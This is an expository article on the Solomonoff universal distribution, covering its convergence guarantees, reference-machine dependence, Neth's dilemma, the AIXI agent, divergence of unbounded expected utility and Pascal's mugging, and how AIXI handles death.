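# The universal distribution as a basis for prediction and utility, and how a simulator could manipulate it

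## What is the universal distribution, and which programs does it count?

The universal distribution is a probability distribution over strings of data. A string gets a high probability if some short computer program prints it, and a low one if only long programs do. Ray Solomonoff proposed it in 1964 as a general starting point for induction, which means working out what to expect next from what has been observed so far. It is also called the universal prior or Solomonoff prior, where a prior is the set of probabilities a reasoner holds before seeing any evidence. Theorists have since also used it as a measure of how much each observer counts and as a language for writing down an agent's goal. All of these uses depend on which programs the distribution counts. It counts every program, including those that compute an entire universe and then read data out of it.

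### Strings, machines and program length

A bit string is a finite sequence of 0s and 1s, and any digital record is one. Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, treats an observer's whole experience as a single bit string that grows with time, like the file in which a robot saves its camera signal.

Programs are bit strings too. They run on a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can imitate any other Turing machine, given a description of it. In *Algorithmic Probability, Heuristic Programming and AGI*, Solomonoff uses what theorists call a monotone machine, which has three tapes. It reads the program from an input tape in one direction only, does its scratch work on a second tape, and writes its output on a third, also in one direction, so it can never take back a bit it has printed.

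The complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x on a chosen universal machine, or programming language, called the reference machine. Switching to another reference machine changes K(x) by at most the size of a translator between the two. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) compare a thousand 9s in a row with a thousand random digits. A one-line loop prints the 9s, but the random digits have no pattern to exploit, so even the shortest program that prints them has to include all of them.

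The input tape has no mark to show where a program stops, so the program's own bits must show it. A prefix-free code makes this possible because no codeword is the beginning of another, so a reader can tell where each one ends. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* gives a recipe for turning any string into such a codeword. In ordinary binary, for example, the string 10110 becomes 1110 101 10110. The first part, 1110, shows that the length takes three digits to write, the second part gives that length, five, as 101, and the third part is the string itself. The machine counts 1s up to the first 0, reads that many bits to learn the string's length, and then reads a string of that length.

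### The sum over programs

The universal distribution gives a string x the probability

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here U is the reference machine, ℓ(p) is the length of program p in bits, and U(p) = x* means that the output begins with x. A one-bit program contributes a half to the sum, and each additional bit halves the contribution. The sum includes only minimal programs, which would no longer make the machine print all of x if their last bit were removed. One string has many minimal programs of very different lengths. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) points out that *minimal* does not mean *shortest*. The condition excludes only copies of a program with useless bits added to the end.

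M(x) is also the probability that the reference machine prints something beginning with x when a fair coin toss sets each cell of its input tape. The tape begins with a given program of ℓ bits with probability 2 to the minus ℓ. No minimal program for x is the beginning of another, so the tape can begin with at most one of them, and adding their probabilities gives M(x).

To predict the next bit b after data x, divide one such probability by another:

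$$M(b \mid x) = \frac{M(xb)}{M(x)}$$

A machine with only four programs illustrates the rule. It is not universal, because it can't print anything that starts with a 1, but the arithmetic is the same.

| Program | Output | Weight | Fits 01? | Fits 010? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0000... | 1/2 | no | no |
| 10 | 0101... | 1/4 | yes | yes |
| 110 | 0110110... | 1/8 | yes | no |
| 111 | 0111... | 1/8 | yes | no |

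Every program here prints 0 first, so M(0) = 1. Suppose the data so far are 01. Program 0 is eliminated, and the other three have a total weight of 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1/2. Only program 10 prints a 0 next, so the probability of a 0 is 1/4 divided by 1/2, which is 1/2. If the next bit is 0, only program 10 remains, and the predictor, meaning whoever uses the distribution to forecast, is certain that a 1 will follow. If the next bit is 1, programs 110 and 111 remain with equal weights, and the bit after that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The predictor learns only by eliminating programs, so the remaining ones keep the same weights relative to each other.

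Rathmanner and Hutter derive the greater weight of shorter programs from indifference, by treating all inputs of some fixed length as equally likely. A shorter program leaves more bits free, so more inputs begin with it. Of the eight three-bit inputs to the toy machine, four begin with 0, two begin with 10, and 110 and 111 have one each, which gives the weights in the table. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* describes this as assuming a random program, whereas a sceptic about induction assumes a random history. If every history of a given length were equally likely, the next bit would be equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever had come before, so nobody could learn to predict it.

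Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, doubts that this amounts to a deep argument for simplicity. Many computable sources of random input other than fair coin tosses generate exactly the same family of universal distributions, and for those sources the simple link between program length and weight disappears. Sterkenburg thinks the distribution works for prediction because it includes every computable hypothesis. This objection affects the reasons for trusting the distribution but not its definition.

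### Hypotheses that involve chance

All four toy programs are deterministic, but many scientific hypotheses only give probabilities. The sum can include these too, because a program can keep reading input after it starts to print. Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, distinguish deterministic programs from samplers, which read their code and then use further input bits as random numbers.

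The simplest sampler has c bits of code that amount to "copy the rest of the input to the output". It can produce a given string x of n bits in just one way, when the bits after the code are x itself. Its contribution to M(x) is then

$$2^{-(c+n)} = 2^{-c} \times 2^{-n}$$

The first factor is the weight of the hypothesis that the data are coin tosses. The second is the probability which that hypothesis gives to x. One can regroup the entire sum in this manner, and it turns into a weighted average of hypotheses:

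$$\xi(x) = \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\, \nu(x)$$

Each ν is a rule that assigns probabilities to strings, and the average includes every rule whose values some program can approximate from below. K(ν) is the length of the shortest program for the rule. M and ξ agree up to a constant factor, so one can think either of random programs or of a Bayesian who starts with a list of hypotheses and gives the simpler ones more weight. In Solomonoff's description, each hypothesis's weight at any moment is its starting weight times the probability it assigned to the data already seen.

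Some of the samplers carry out whole statistical procedures. Troiani and Murfet build one that draws a parameter at random from a prior, refines it as the data grow, and prints samples from the resulting model. For the class of models they consider, the probability it assigns to any data is within a factor of about 5.2 of the exact Bayesian probability, regardless of the amount of data.

A program n bits longer than the shortest contributes only 2 to the minus n as much to the sum, so Rathmanner and Hutter treat M(x) as roughly 2 to the minus K(x). This is fine for intuition, but K(x) concerns only programs that output x and nothing more, while M(x) also includes programs that continue after x. A program that prints 0 forever contributes the same amount to the probability of ten zeros and of ten billion, yet a program that prints exactly n zeros has to contain the number n. For machines that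 halt after printing a complete string, the sum does match 2 to the minus K(x) up to a constant factor, by a result that *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) calls the coding theorem. Sterkenburg notes that for strings that may continue, the match fails even if K(x) is replaced with the length of the shortest program whose output begins with x.

Solomonoff had most of these ideas early, in rough form. In the abstract of *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964), he listed four models of induction and acknowledged that the paper has few rigorous results. One of the models is Bayesian, with prior probabilities based on the lengths of inputs to a universal Turing machine. Leonid Levin, a student of the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, supplied the precise framework of monotone machines around 1970. Solomonoff then proved in *Complexity-Based Induction Systems*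 (1978) that the predictions converge on the true probabilities whenever a computable process generates the data.

### Silent programs and slow ones

A program may stop printing, either because it halts or because it runs forever without producing another bit. If we change the toy machine so that 111 prints 011 and then nothing more, M(011) is 1/4, M(0110) is 1/8 and M(0111) is zero. The two continuations sum to 1/8 less than M(011) because program 111 fits the data so far but gives no next bit. In general, M(x0) + M(x1) may be less than M(x). Theorists call a function of this kind a semimeasure, whereas for a probability measure the sum always equals M(x).

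Some writers interpret the missing share as the chance that the world ends. Sterkenburg finds this strained, because the data could just as well encode an ending, and regards the missing share as a drawback of a definition that admits every kind of program. Solomonoff also described a repair that rescales the probabilities of the two possible next bits so that they add up to one. In the altered toy case, the repaired forecast gives probability one to a 0 after 011.

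The weight of a program in the formula for M depends on its length but not its running time, so a program that prints x at once has the same weight as an equally long one that takes a trillion years. This makes M hard to calculate. One can run all programs in parallel, a few steps at a time, and add the weight of each as soon as it prints x. The running total never falls, and it approaches M(x). But no general method can distinguish a program that will never print x from one that is merely slow, so nobody knows at any stage how much weight is still to be added.

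The universal distribution doesn't penalize programs for running time, which greatly affects what counts as simple. *Law without law* (2017) considers the present state of the universe. If the initial state and the laws of nature both have short descriptions, then a short program can contain both, plus the time elapsed since the Big Bang, and compute the present state. The elapsed time can be written as a number with 61 decimal digits, which takes about 200 bits. The computation would be immense, but that doesn't make the program longer.

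Chance events complicate this. The rule for a coin toss is short, but the record of a billion tosses typically has a complexity of about a billion bits. *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything* therefore describes the algorithm behind our universe as the physical laws plus the information about past noise. A program that computes a universe with chance events must get that information from its own code or from random input bits. In both cases, each bit halves the program's contribution to the universal distribution.

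### Laws, pointer and output rule

A program that computes a universe does not by itself predict an observer's data, because it does not specify which part of that universe the observer sees. Hutter's camera, for example, films only a small part of one planet. Hutter therefore splits a complete theory into two programs. One generates the universe, and the other takes that universe as input and extracts what a particular observer sees. The theory must reproduce the observer's past data exactly, and its length is the sum of the two programs' lengths.

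The first bits to count are those that specify the laws and the initial conditions. Hutter guesses that a program for the standard model of particle physics plus gravity would fill about ten pages, or 20,000 bytes, and that the shortest version might be a tenth of that, or 16,000 bits.

A program also needs bits to read the data out. Some of these bits form a pointer, which picks out one place, observer or data stream. Hutter sorts all the stars that have ever existed by date of creation and finds that an index for the Sun takes 75 bits. Three more bits select the Earth from eight planets, and 33 select one person from seven billion. The total of 111 bits is tiny compared with the description of the laws, but it divides the program's weight by more than 10^33.

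Those 111 bits only choose among candidates that other code has already found. The program also needs an output rule that specifies which features of the computed universe to write out as data, and in what format. This rule has to identify stars and people from fields and particles, and then the signal in a camera or an optic nerve. Hutter counts the rule as part of the extracting program, but the three figures leave it out, so they are better read as a lower bound on that program's length than as an estimate of it.

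If we didn't count the bits needed to locate our universe in a program's output, silly theories would win. One extremely short program writes the whole numbers in binary end to end (1, 10, 11, 100, 101 and so on). Its output contains every finite string, including a complete recording of our universe. But the pointer to where the recording begins takes about as many bits as the recording itself, which offsets the bits saved by not describing the laws. A program that runs every possible program in turn does better. Its pointer has to identify the program for our universe, so the total number of bits exceeds the direct theory's by only a constant.

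Less exotic theories also involve a tradeoff between simple laws and a simple output rule. Hutter compares an Earth-centred model of the planets with a Sun-centred one, using the astronomical tables available in 1600. Those tables record the sky as seen from the Earth, so the Earth-centred model needs only a simple output rule. The Sun-centred model has simpler laws but needs a change of coordinates. If both fit the tables perfectly, the Sun-centred model has the shorter program only if its simpler laws shorten the program by more than the change of coordinates lengthens it.

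A program's weight in the sum for M(x) depends only on its total length. Suppose one program uses 2,000 bits for the laws of a universe and 300 for the pointer and output rule that yield x, while another uses 1,900 and 420. The second program is 20 bits longer, so it gets about a millionth of the weight of the first. If its pointer were 40 bits shorter, the ratio would be reversed. Either program counts as long as the bits it reads out of its universe begin with x, even if that universe has no inhabitants or isn't the one the predictor lives in.

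## What does the universal distribution guarantee as a predictor?

If a computable process generates the data, the total error of a predictor that uses the universal distribution stays below a limit proportional to the complexity of the process, however long the data run. Solomonoff proved this convergence theorem in 1978, and it is the main argument for using the distribution.

### Dominance

The theorem needs only one property of the sum over programs. In the form ξ, the distribution is a weighted sum of hypotheses, and no term in it is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any single term. Let μ be the computable distribution that really generates the data. Then, for every string x,

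$$\xi(x) \ge 2^{-K(\mu)}\,\mu(x)$$

Theorists call this dominance. The factor in front of μ(x) doesn't depend on x. If a source takes 10 bits to specify, the mixture gives every string, of any length, at least 1/1,024 of the probability the source gives it. M agrees with ξ up to a constant factor, so M also dominates every computable distribution, with a slightly different constant.

This already solves a problem with earlier theories. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule says that after n sunrises in a row, the chance of another is (n+1)/(n+2). Laplace counted 5,000 years of sunrises, which leaves a chance of 1 in 1,826,215 that the sun fails to rise tomorrow. But the same rule gives k further sunrises a probability of (n+1)/(n+k+1), which shrinks to zero as k grows, so no amount of evidence can raise the probability that the sun will always rise above zero. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian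 Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) shows that the universal distribution avoids this problem. A very short program prints 1 forever, so an endless run of 1s starts with positive weight, and its probability approaches one as the 1s accumulate.

### A limited budget of errors

The bound on errors is easiest to see when the source is deterministic. Suppose the data are a fixed sequence, and the shortest program that prints it is K bits long. If x is the first n bits, M(x) is the product of the probabilities that the predictor gave to each bit as it arrived. The product starts at 1 and can't fall below 2 to the minus K, because the K-bit program contributes that much at every stage. Each time the true bit gets less than half the probability, the product falls by more than half, so this can happen at most K times.

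On the toy machine with four programs, the sequence 0101... has a two-bit program. The predictor gives the second and third bits probability 1/2 each and every other bit probability 1, so the probability of the whole sequence is halved exactly twice. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* derives a similar limit for every deterministic computable source, where the number of prediction errors is at most of the order of the sequence's complexity.

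For a source that involves chance, even a perfect predictor gets bits wrong, so the theorem compares the predictor's probabilities with the true ones:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbf{E}\Big[\big(M(1\mid x_{<t}) - \mu(1\mid x_{<t})\big)^2\Big] \le \frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu)$$

Here x_{<t} is the data before step t, and E is the average over data that μ might generate. The bound holds up to a small additive constant. M here is the rescaled version, in which the probabilities of the two possible next bits add up to one. Rescaling never lowers the probability of a string, so dominance still holds.

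Hutter sets out the derivation in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*. He measures the gap between source and predictor at each step by the relative entropy, which is the expected logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the predicted one. The probabilities of successive bits multiply, so their logarithms add, and the gaps for the first n bits sum to the expected value of ln(μ(x)/M(x)), where x is the string of those n bits. By dominance, this sum is at most K(μ) ln 2. By a standard inequality, the squared difference between the two probabilities is at most half the relative entropy, which gives the factor of a half in the bound on squared error.

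For a source of 1,000 bits, the bound is about 347. This limits the sum of squared errors, not the number of mistakes. A forecast that is off by 0.1 adds only 0.01 to that sum, so the bound allows nearly 35,000 such forecasts.

Hutter noticed that the squared-error bound doesn't limit how many wrong guesses the universal predictor makes. Suppose an informed predictor, which knows μ, errs at step n with probability 1/n². Its expected number of errors is finite. The universal predictor could err with probability 1/n, which adds up to infinity, without violating the bound. Hutter therefore proved a separate bound for the case where both predictors guess each bit at random, using their own probabilities. If the informed predictor makes E errors on average, the universal predictor averages at most H + √(2EH) more, where H is about K(μ) ln 2. If K(μ) is 1,000 bits and E is one million, the excess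 is at most about 38,000 errors, or under 4 per cent of E.

The forecasts also converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. Hutter and Muchnik (2007) distinguish this from convergence on every sequence that counts as random for the source, a stronger property that Solomonoff's theorem doesn't establish.

### When the errors come and what they cost

All of these bounds limit total error. Hutter acknowledges in his 2007 paper that, after a fixed number of observations, they "give no guarantee on the next instance". The predictor can make its errors early, or it can make its first serious one after a trillion good forecasts.

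Suppose the true program has 1,000 bits, and a rival program of 990 bits prints the same first million bits but then gets the next bit wrong. The rival is ten bits shorter, so it has 1,024 times the weight of the true program, and the first million bits don't change that ratio because both programs print them. If we ignore all other programs, the predictor then gives the true next bit a probability of only 1/1,025, with no warning in the data. That probability uses about ten of the 1,000 halvings that the theorem's bound allows. The true bit rules out the rival, and the predictor is right from that point on.

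For a simple computable sequence such as endless 1s, Hutter proved that the universal distribution assigns a wrong bit at step n a probability of 2^(-K(n)), up to a constant factor. Most large numbers are complex, so this probability is usually tiny, but it jumps whenever n has a short description. After seeing only sunrises, the predictor assigns a higher probability to the sun failing to rise on day 2^20 than on a nearby day with no special pattern. Rathmanner and Hutter find this less absurd than it looks, because the jumps have a finite total, real processes do sometimes change at simple numbers, and a reasoner unsure how many sunrises have occurred would average out the jumps.

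Another bound limits the errors still to come after n observations. It replaces K(μ) with the complexity of μ given the data so far, plus K(n). Rathmanner and Hutter give the example of a camera that keeps sending the same picture, which takes a million bits to describe. The original bound allows about a million errors. After one picture, "repeat that" fully describes the source, so the new bound allows only a few more. The new bound improves on the original when the past contains most of the information about the source. If the source will change in a way that the past doesn't reveal, the description of the change still counts towards the bound.

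The bounds also provide little assurance about harm. Hutter extends them from forecasts to decisions by giving each step a loss between 0 and 1. If a predictor that knows a deterministic 1,000-bit source would lose nothing, the universal predictor loses at most about 1,386 units in total. That limit is reassuring over billions of small bets, but it still allows the maximum loss of one unit on any given step, so it offers little comfort to someone whose next decision could ruin them.

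### The choice of reference machine

K(μ) depends on the reference machine, so switching machines can raise the squared-error bound by up to 0.35c, where c is the length in bits of the program that translates between them. A 100-bit translator can raise it by up to about 35.

Hutter considers 100 a reasonable size for a constant like c, and perhaps even 2^30, but not 2^500. A c of 2^30 bits can raise the bound by 372 million, and the definition of a universal machine doesn't exclude even 2^500. The theorem holds for every universal machine, including absurd ones, so it doesn't establish whether a human lifetime of data is enough to make up for a bad choice of machine.

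Rathmanner and Hutter acknowledge that for any short string x and any continuation y, some universal machine predicts y after x. Such a machine is easy to build. If the program begins with 0, it prints x and then y. If the program begins with 1, it hands the remaining bits to an ordinary universal machine. Suppose x is a string that the ordinary machine gives a probability of 2^-100. On the new machine the one-bit program has half of all the weight, so after x the predictor is all but certain of y. Every ordinary program has become just one bit longer, so the bound on total squared error has grown by only 0.35. A nearly unchanged guarantee is compatible with an arbitrary next forecast. (An agent can suffer longer than a mere forecaster, since a false forecast may keep it away from the observations that would correct it.)

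As a remedy, Rathmanner and Hutter propose putting all relevant knowledge, up to the whole of science, in front of x. The string is then long, and reasonable machines should mostly agree on what follows. This works for machines whose translators are short compared with the scientific record, but not for all machines, because the construction above can use that whole record as its x. Some restriction to natural machines is therefore necessary, and they admit that there is no agreed formal definition of "natural". The obvious definition is a machine that is simple to describe, but measuring that simplicity requires another machine.

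The forum post *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* asks whether this means that complexity is subjective. One reply argues that every language has its own bias, with Turing machines favouring discrete systems such as cellular automata and English favouring explanations in terms of minds.

### Sources that no program can generate

The theorem assumes that the source is computable. Rathmanner and Hutter think that every known physical system meets this condition. They also show that for any source, computable or not, the expected log error of M exceeds that of a given computable predictor by at most the predictor's complexity times ln 2. For example, suppose a coin's bias is an incomputable number. Laplace's rule estimates the bias from the tosses and has a short program, so M does about as well as the rule.

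The universal distribution predicts badly only where every computable predictor does too. *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* describes an alien who claims to own a device that decides questions a given formal language can't define. A universal distribution based on that language gives the claim zero probability, whereas a person would give it a small positive probability. For the ordinary universal distribution, the corresponding device would correctly report whether any given program halts.

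M can forecast the device's answers well even though it gives the device zero probability. To reproduce the answers for the first n programs, a program needs only n and the number of them that halt, since it can run all n until that many have halted, and the rest never will. For a million answers, these two numbers take about 40 bits plus some overhead, so M predicts most of the answers well. M does much worse with a device that prints the binary digits of the probability that a random program halts. No program much shorter than the output can reproduce it, and M never does appreciably better than a coin toss.

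The post also argues that every formal definition of induction has a blind spot of this sort. For any distribution P, the phrase "the first string to which P assigns less than some tiny probability" is a short description, so the string it describes seems to deserve a higher probability than P assigns. One commenter objected that nobody can compute the string from the description. The author replied that we can't be sure physics rules out a device that finds it.

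A less exotic case is a world that contains other users of the universal distribution. These users compute something incomputable, so their world isn't among the hypotheses. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) treat having the true world among the hypotheses as the condition for convergence. Game theorists call this condition a grain of truth. The paper restores it for idealised agents by enlarging the set of hypotheses with reflective oracles, which are mathematical devices that answer questions about programs, including programs that may consult the oracle.

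### Neth's dilemma

Nobody can compute M exactly, and the forecasts are harder to approximate than M itself. The running total for M(x) only rises, but a forecast is the ratio of two running totals, so it can rise or fall. Suppose a fast 30-bit program fits the data and predicts a 0, while a 20-bit program also fits but predicts a 1 and takes a billion years to print the data. Anyone who approximates M by running programs in parallel will favour 0 for a billion years, and then favour 1 by about a thousand to one.

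Rathmanner and Hutter reply that an ideal can be useful even if nobody can reach it. No computer can search every possible game of chess, yet a full search defines perfect play, and programs that search a small part of the tree beat world champions. They also cite researchers who used ordinary compression software in place of K(x) to reconstruct the family tree of 24 mammals from their DNA. These examples are good reasons to value the ideal, but they don't show that the theorem holds for an approximation. An old argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam shows that it can't hold for any computable one.

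Sterkenburg gives a short version of the argument, which Putnam published in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic. For any computable predictor p, we can build a sequence one bit at a time by computing p's forecast and writing down whichever bit p gives the lower probability, or a 0 if the forecast is even. The sequence is computable because p is. But p never gives the true next bit a probability above one half, so it never learns the sequence. M does learn it, with a total loss of roughly the length of p's program. Therefore M can't be computable, and no computable predictor can match its guarantee.

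Sven Neth's *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) builds on this by arguing that the usual replies to the two best-known complaints about the universal distribution conflict. One complaint is that the distribution depends on the choice of reference machine, and defenders reply that distributions based on different machines converge as data accumulate. The other is that the distribution is incomputable, and defenders reply that computable approximations exist. Neth argues that the second reply undermines the first, because computable approximations don't always converge.

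Putnam's sequence, z, shows that two approximations of M can disagree forever, even when they are given the same data. Let q be the equal mixture of p and the hypothesis that the data are z. Then q is also computable, and it has as good a claim as p to approximate M, since M includes a program for z too. If the data are in fact z, q gives each next bit a probability above 0.999 after ten bits, while p never gives one a probability above a half. A defender can keep M, which guarantees eventual agreement but whose forecasts can't be computed, or switch to a computable approximation and lose that guarantee.

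Even for M, the guarantee has exceptions. Sterkenburg reports that for each pair of universal predictors of this kind, there are sequences on which their forecasts never converge. Such sequences have probability zero under any computable source, so these exceptions matter less than the failure of the approximations.

Neth considers the answer that approximations are only tools for finding out what the ideal recommends, so they needn't converge themselves. But such a tool is most useful when its error is known, and the slow programs prevent us from knowing it. Another answer is to fix a class of computable hypotheses, such as those that run within a time limit, and allow only approximations that are mixtures giving every member of the class positive weight. These mixtures converge on each other for sources in the class, and versions of the error bound hold for them. However, the guarantee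 is no longer universal, and somebody has to choose the class.

A more practical answer is that z is an unusual source. Generating z requires computing p's forecasts and then contradicting them, which takes at least as much computation as p itself. Observations of weather or ravens aren't generated this way. If nothing in the environment models the predictor, an approximation may do well for as long as anyone wants to use it. The dilemma remains serious for data that come from someone who knows how the predictor works and has the computing power to run it.

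### How far the argument reaches

The proof of the convergence theorem works for any prior that gives the true source some positive weight w, with ln(1/w) in place of K(μ) ln 2. The theorem is therefore a reason not to rule out any computable hypothesis in advance, but it doesn't justify the more specific choice of coin-toss weights on a familiar machine.

Any prior over infinitely many programs must weakly favour simplicity, because its probabilities can't total more than one. At most 1,000 programs can each have a probability of 1/1,000 or more, so beyond some length every program must have less. But a prior can still give million-bit programs more weight than ten-bit ones. Hutter shows that no other prior with a short program gives a bound that is better by more than a constant. This favours the universal weights, though the reference machine determines which programs are short and how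 large the constant is. Halving the weight for each extra bit still needs a separate defence, and so does choosing a machine on which physics looks simple.

The theorem also concerns only forecasts. If two programs print the same data forever and one is 20 bits shorter, the shorter one always keeps about a million times more weight, whatever is observed. One program might compute the laws of physics directly, while the other computes a universe with different laws, in which some machine reproduces the same observations. Convergence doesn't help a reasoner determine which of these worlds is real, so the reasoner can rely only on the prior.

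## What happens when an agent computes expected utility with it?

To choose by expected utility, an agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome of an action by its probability, adds up the products, and takes the action with the highest total. If the probabilities come from the universal distribution, a program with a trillionth of the total weight barely changes a predicted probability, but it can determine the agent's choice if it describes high enough stakes. A false hypothesis can also last forever if it concerns only actions the agent never tries.

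### AIXI

Hutter proposed the standard agent of this kind, AIXI, in 2000. It interacts with its environment in cycles. In each cycle it takes an action and then receives a percept, which consists of an observation, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward. The programs that AIXI considers therefore read the agent's actions and print percepts in response. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, defines the agent in one line:

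$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The letters a, o and r stand for actions, observations and rewards, k is the current cycle, and m is the last cycle of the agent's life. The final sum covers every program q that makes the reference machine U print these observations and rewards in response to these actions, and ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits. The square brackets contain the total reward from cycle k to cycle m. Each of the other sums averages over the percepts (pairs of an observation and a reward) that might come next, and each max picks the best action at that point. Sums and maxima alternate because the agent sees each percept before choosing its next action. Like a predictor, AIXI learns by eliminating programs that contradict the history so far.

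Suppose one cycle remains and only two programs fit the history. A 10-bit program gives a reward of 1 for action A and 0 for B, while a 12-bit program gives 0 for A and 5 for B. The shorter program has four times the weight, so the weighted rewards are 4 for A and 5 for B, and AIXI chooses B. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so doubling the reward is enough to offset it.

Later work mostly uses a more general formula for the value of a policy π, which is a rule that picks an action after every possible history:

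$$V^{\pi}_{\xi} = \sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\ \sum_{h_{1:t}} \gamma_t\, r_t\, \xi^{\pi}(h_{1:t})$$

Here h₁:ₜ is a history of t cycles, rₜ is the reward in its last cycle, and γₜ is a discount that makes distant rewards count for less. ξ is the universal mixture of environments, and ξ^π(h₁:ₜ) is the probability ξ assigns to that history if the agent follows policy π. AIXI is the policy with the highest value. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discounts add up to 1, every value also lies between 0 and 1.

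*From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that no agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI under the universal prior, but that other agents can do better in particular environments.

### Stakes that grow faster than weights shrink

AIXI's rewards are bounded, but some utility functions are not. For example, someone might think a world with twice as many happy people is always twice as good. With such a utility function, expected utility under the universal distribution has no finite value.

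To see why, take any computable utility function without an upper limit. For every whole number n, there is a program that prints all the agent's past observations, which it contains word for word, and then searches for a future with a utility of at least 4ⁿ and prints that. These programs differ only in n. The rest takes some fixed number of bits, c, and n itself takes about 2 log₂ n more, so the weight is about 2^(-c)/n². The program therefore adds at least this much to the expected utility:

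$$\frac{2^{-c}}{n^2}\times 4^{n}$$

If c and n are both 1,000, the program adds about 2^980, and larger values of n add still more, so the sum grows without limit. More data increase c, but c still stays fixed as n grows, so the sum still diverges. The program also ignores the agent's actions, so every policy gets the same infinite total, and the agent has no basis for preferring one to another. *The trouble with unbounded utility functions (work in progress)* gives a similar argument, in which the programs describe universes of ever greater value.

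A steeper penalty for length doesn't solve the problem. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc, 2007) considers an agent that feeds a number into an unknown function and cares about the output. Its theorem applies to every prior whose weights stay above some positive computable function, however fast that function shrinks.

The proof uses a sequence similar to the Busy Beaver numbers. Put all programs in a numbered list, and let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n programs outputs for the input in question. B exceeds every computable function f infinitely often. A standard theorem allows a program to use its own number in the list, so some program number p outputs f(p) + 1. B(p) is at least as large as that output, so it exceeds f(p). If B exceeded f only finitely many times, adding a large enough constant to f would give a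 computable function that B never exceeds, which the same argument rules out.

De Blanc then turns each record-setting program into a hypothesis about the environment. The hypothesis agrees with all the data, and for the new input it gives the first output whose utility is at least as large as the record. Its probability is at least 1/q(n) for some computable function q. Since B exceeds q infinitely often, infinitely many hypotheses have a utility greater than 1/probability. Each contributes a term of size 1 or more to the expected utility sum, so the sum can't converge.

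*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the result to agents that act repeatedly and judge outcomes by their perceptions. If utility has no upper limit, the expected utility of every policy is infinite or undefined. If utility also has no lower limit, the expected utility of every policy is undefined.

De Blanc discussed a related problem in 2006 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later described it in the blog post *Pascal's Mugging*. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to kill an astronomical number of people otherwise. The stranger needs only a few symbols to name a number far larger than any physical quantity. For example, 3↑↑3 is 7,625,597,484,987, and 3↑↑↑3 is an exponential tower of that many 3s. A program in which the threat is real therefore needs only a few extra bits for the number, so its probability shrinks far more slowly than the stakes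 grow. The opposite hypothesis, in which paying causes the deaths, would cancel this one only if the two had exactly equal weights. Nothing makes them equal, and at these stakes the smallest difference determines the choice.

A single term in the expected utility sum is enough for the mugging to work. De Blanc considers a bounded utility function the simplest remedy. Any bound makes the expectation converge, but only a fairly low one stops the mugger. If the best outcome is 2^300 times as valuable as five dollars, a hypothesis with a probability of 2^-290 can still justify paying. But a low bound also makes the agent nearly indifferent between saving a very large number of people and saving vastly more.

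One could instead keep utility unbounded, which a commenter on the forum post *impossibility results for unbounded utilities* finds acceptable as long as very good and very bad events are unlikely enough. The universal distribution doesn't meet this condition for any computable unbounded utility function, and by de Blanc's theorem neither does any other prior with a computable lower bound. The prior would have to lower an outcome's probability according to its stakes. *Pascal's Muggle* argues that someone who gives a stranger's claim about 10^(10^100) lives a probability below 1 in 10^(10^100) must go on dismissing it even after the stranger performs an obvious miracle, because no realistic amount of evidence can make up for so small a prior.

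De Blanc mentions three other possible ways to avoid divergence: counting fewer programs, using an uncomputable utility function, or defining utility over something other than perceptions. His theorem doesn't apply to the last two, but the sum might still not converge.

### When a program stops printing

Some of the programs in AIXI's mixture stop printing percepts at some point, so the probabilities of the possible next percepts can sum to less than one. A forecaster can ignore the missing probability, but an agent computing expected utility has to assign a value to the percepts ending. AIXI's value formula assigns it zero, because it adds up rewards only over histories that continue.

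In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying. An agent that receives no percept can take no further action. They prove that treating death as a permanent state with zero reward leaves the value of every policy unchanged.

This makes the agent's behaviour depend on where zero lies on the reward scale. With rewards between 0 and 1, death is the worst possible outcome, but subtracting 1 from every reward makes it the best. An agent that knows its environment will then take any action that is certain to kill it. In ordinary decision theory, subtracting a constant from all rewards doesn't change the agent's choices. Martin and colleagues suggest that negative rewards could serve as a safety measure, because such an agent would destroy itself once it became capable enough. They acknowledge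 that a suicidal agent is also dangerous.

They also find that as AIXI survives, its estimate of its risk of death tends to zero, whatever the real risk is. Suppose each cycle carries a 1 per cent risk of death, and a rival hypothesis removes that risk but otherwise makes the same relative predictions. Each cycle the agent survives favours the rival, and only the agent's death could count against it. After 1,000 cycles, the rival's probability relative to the true hypothesis has grown by a factor of about 23,000. The agent doesn't gain the same confidence about actions it has always avoided, such as jumping off a cliff.

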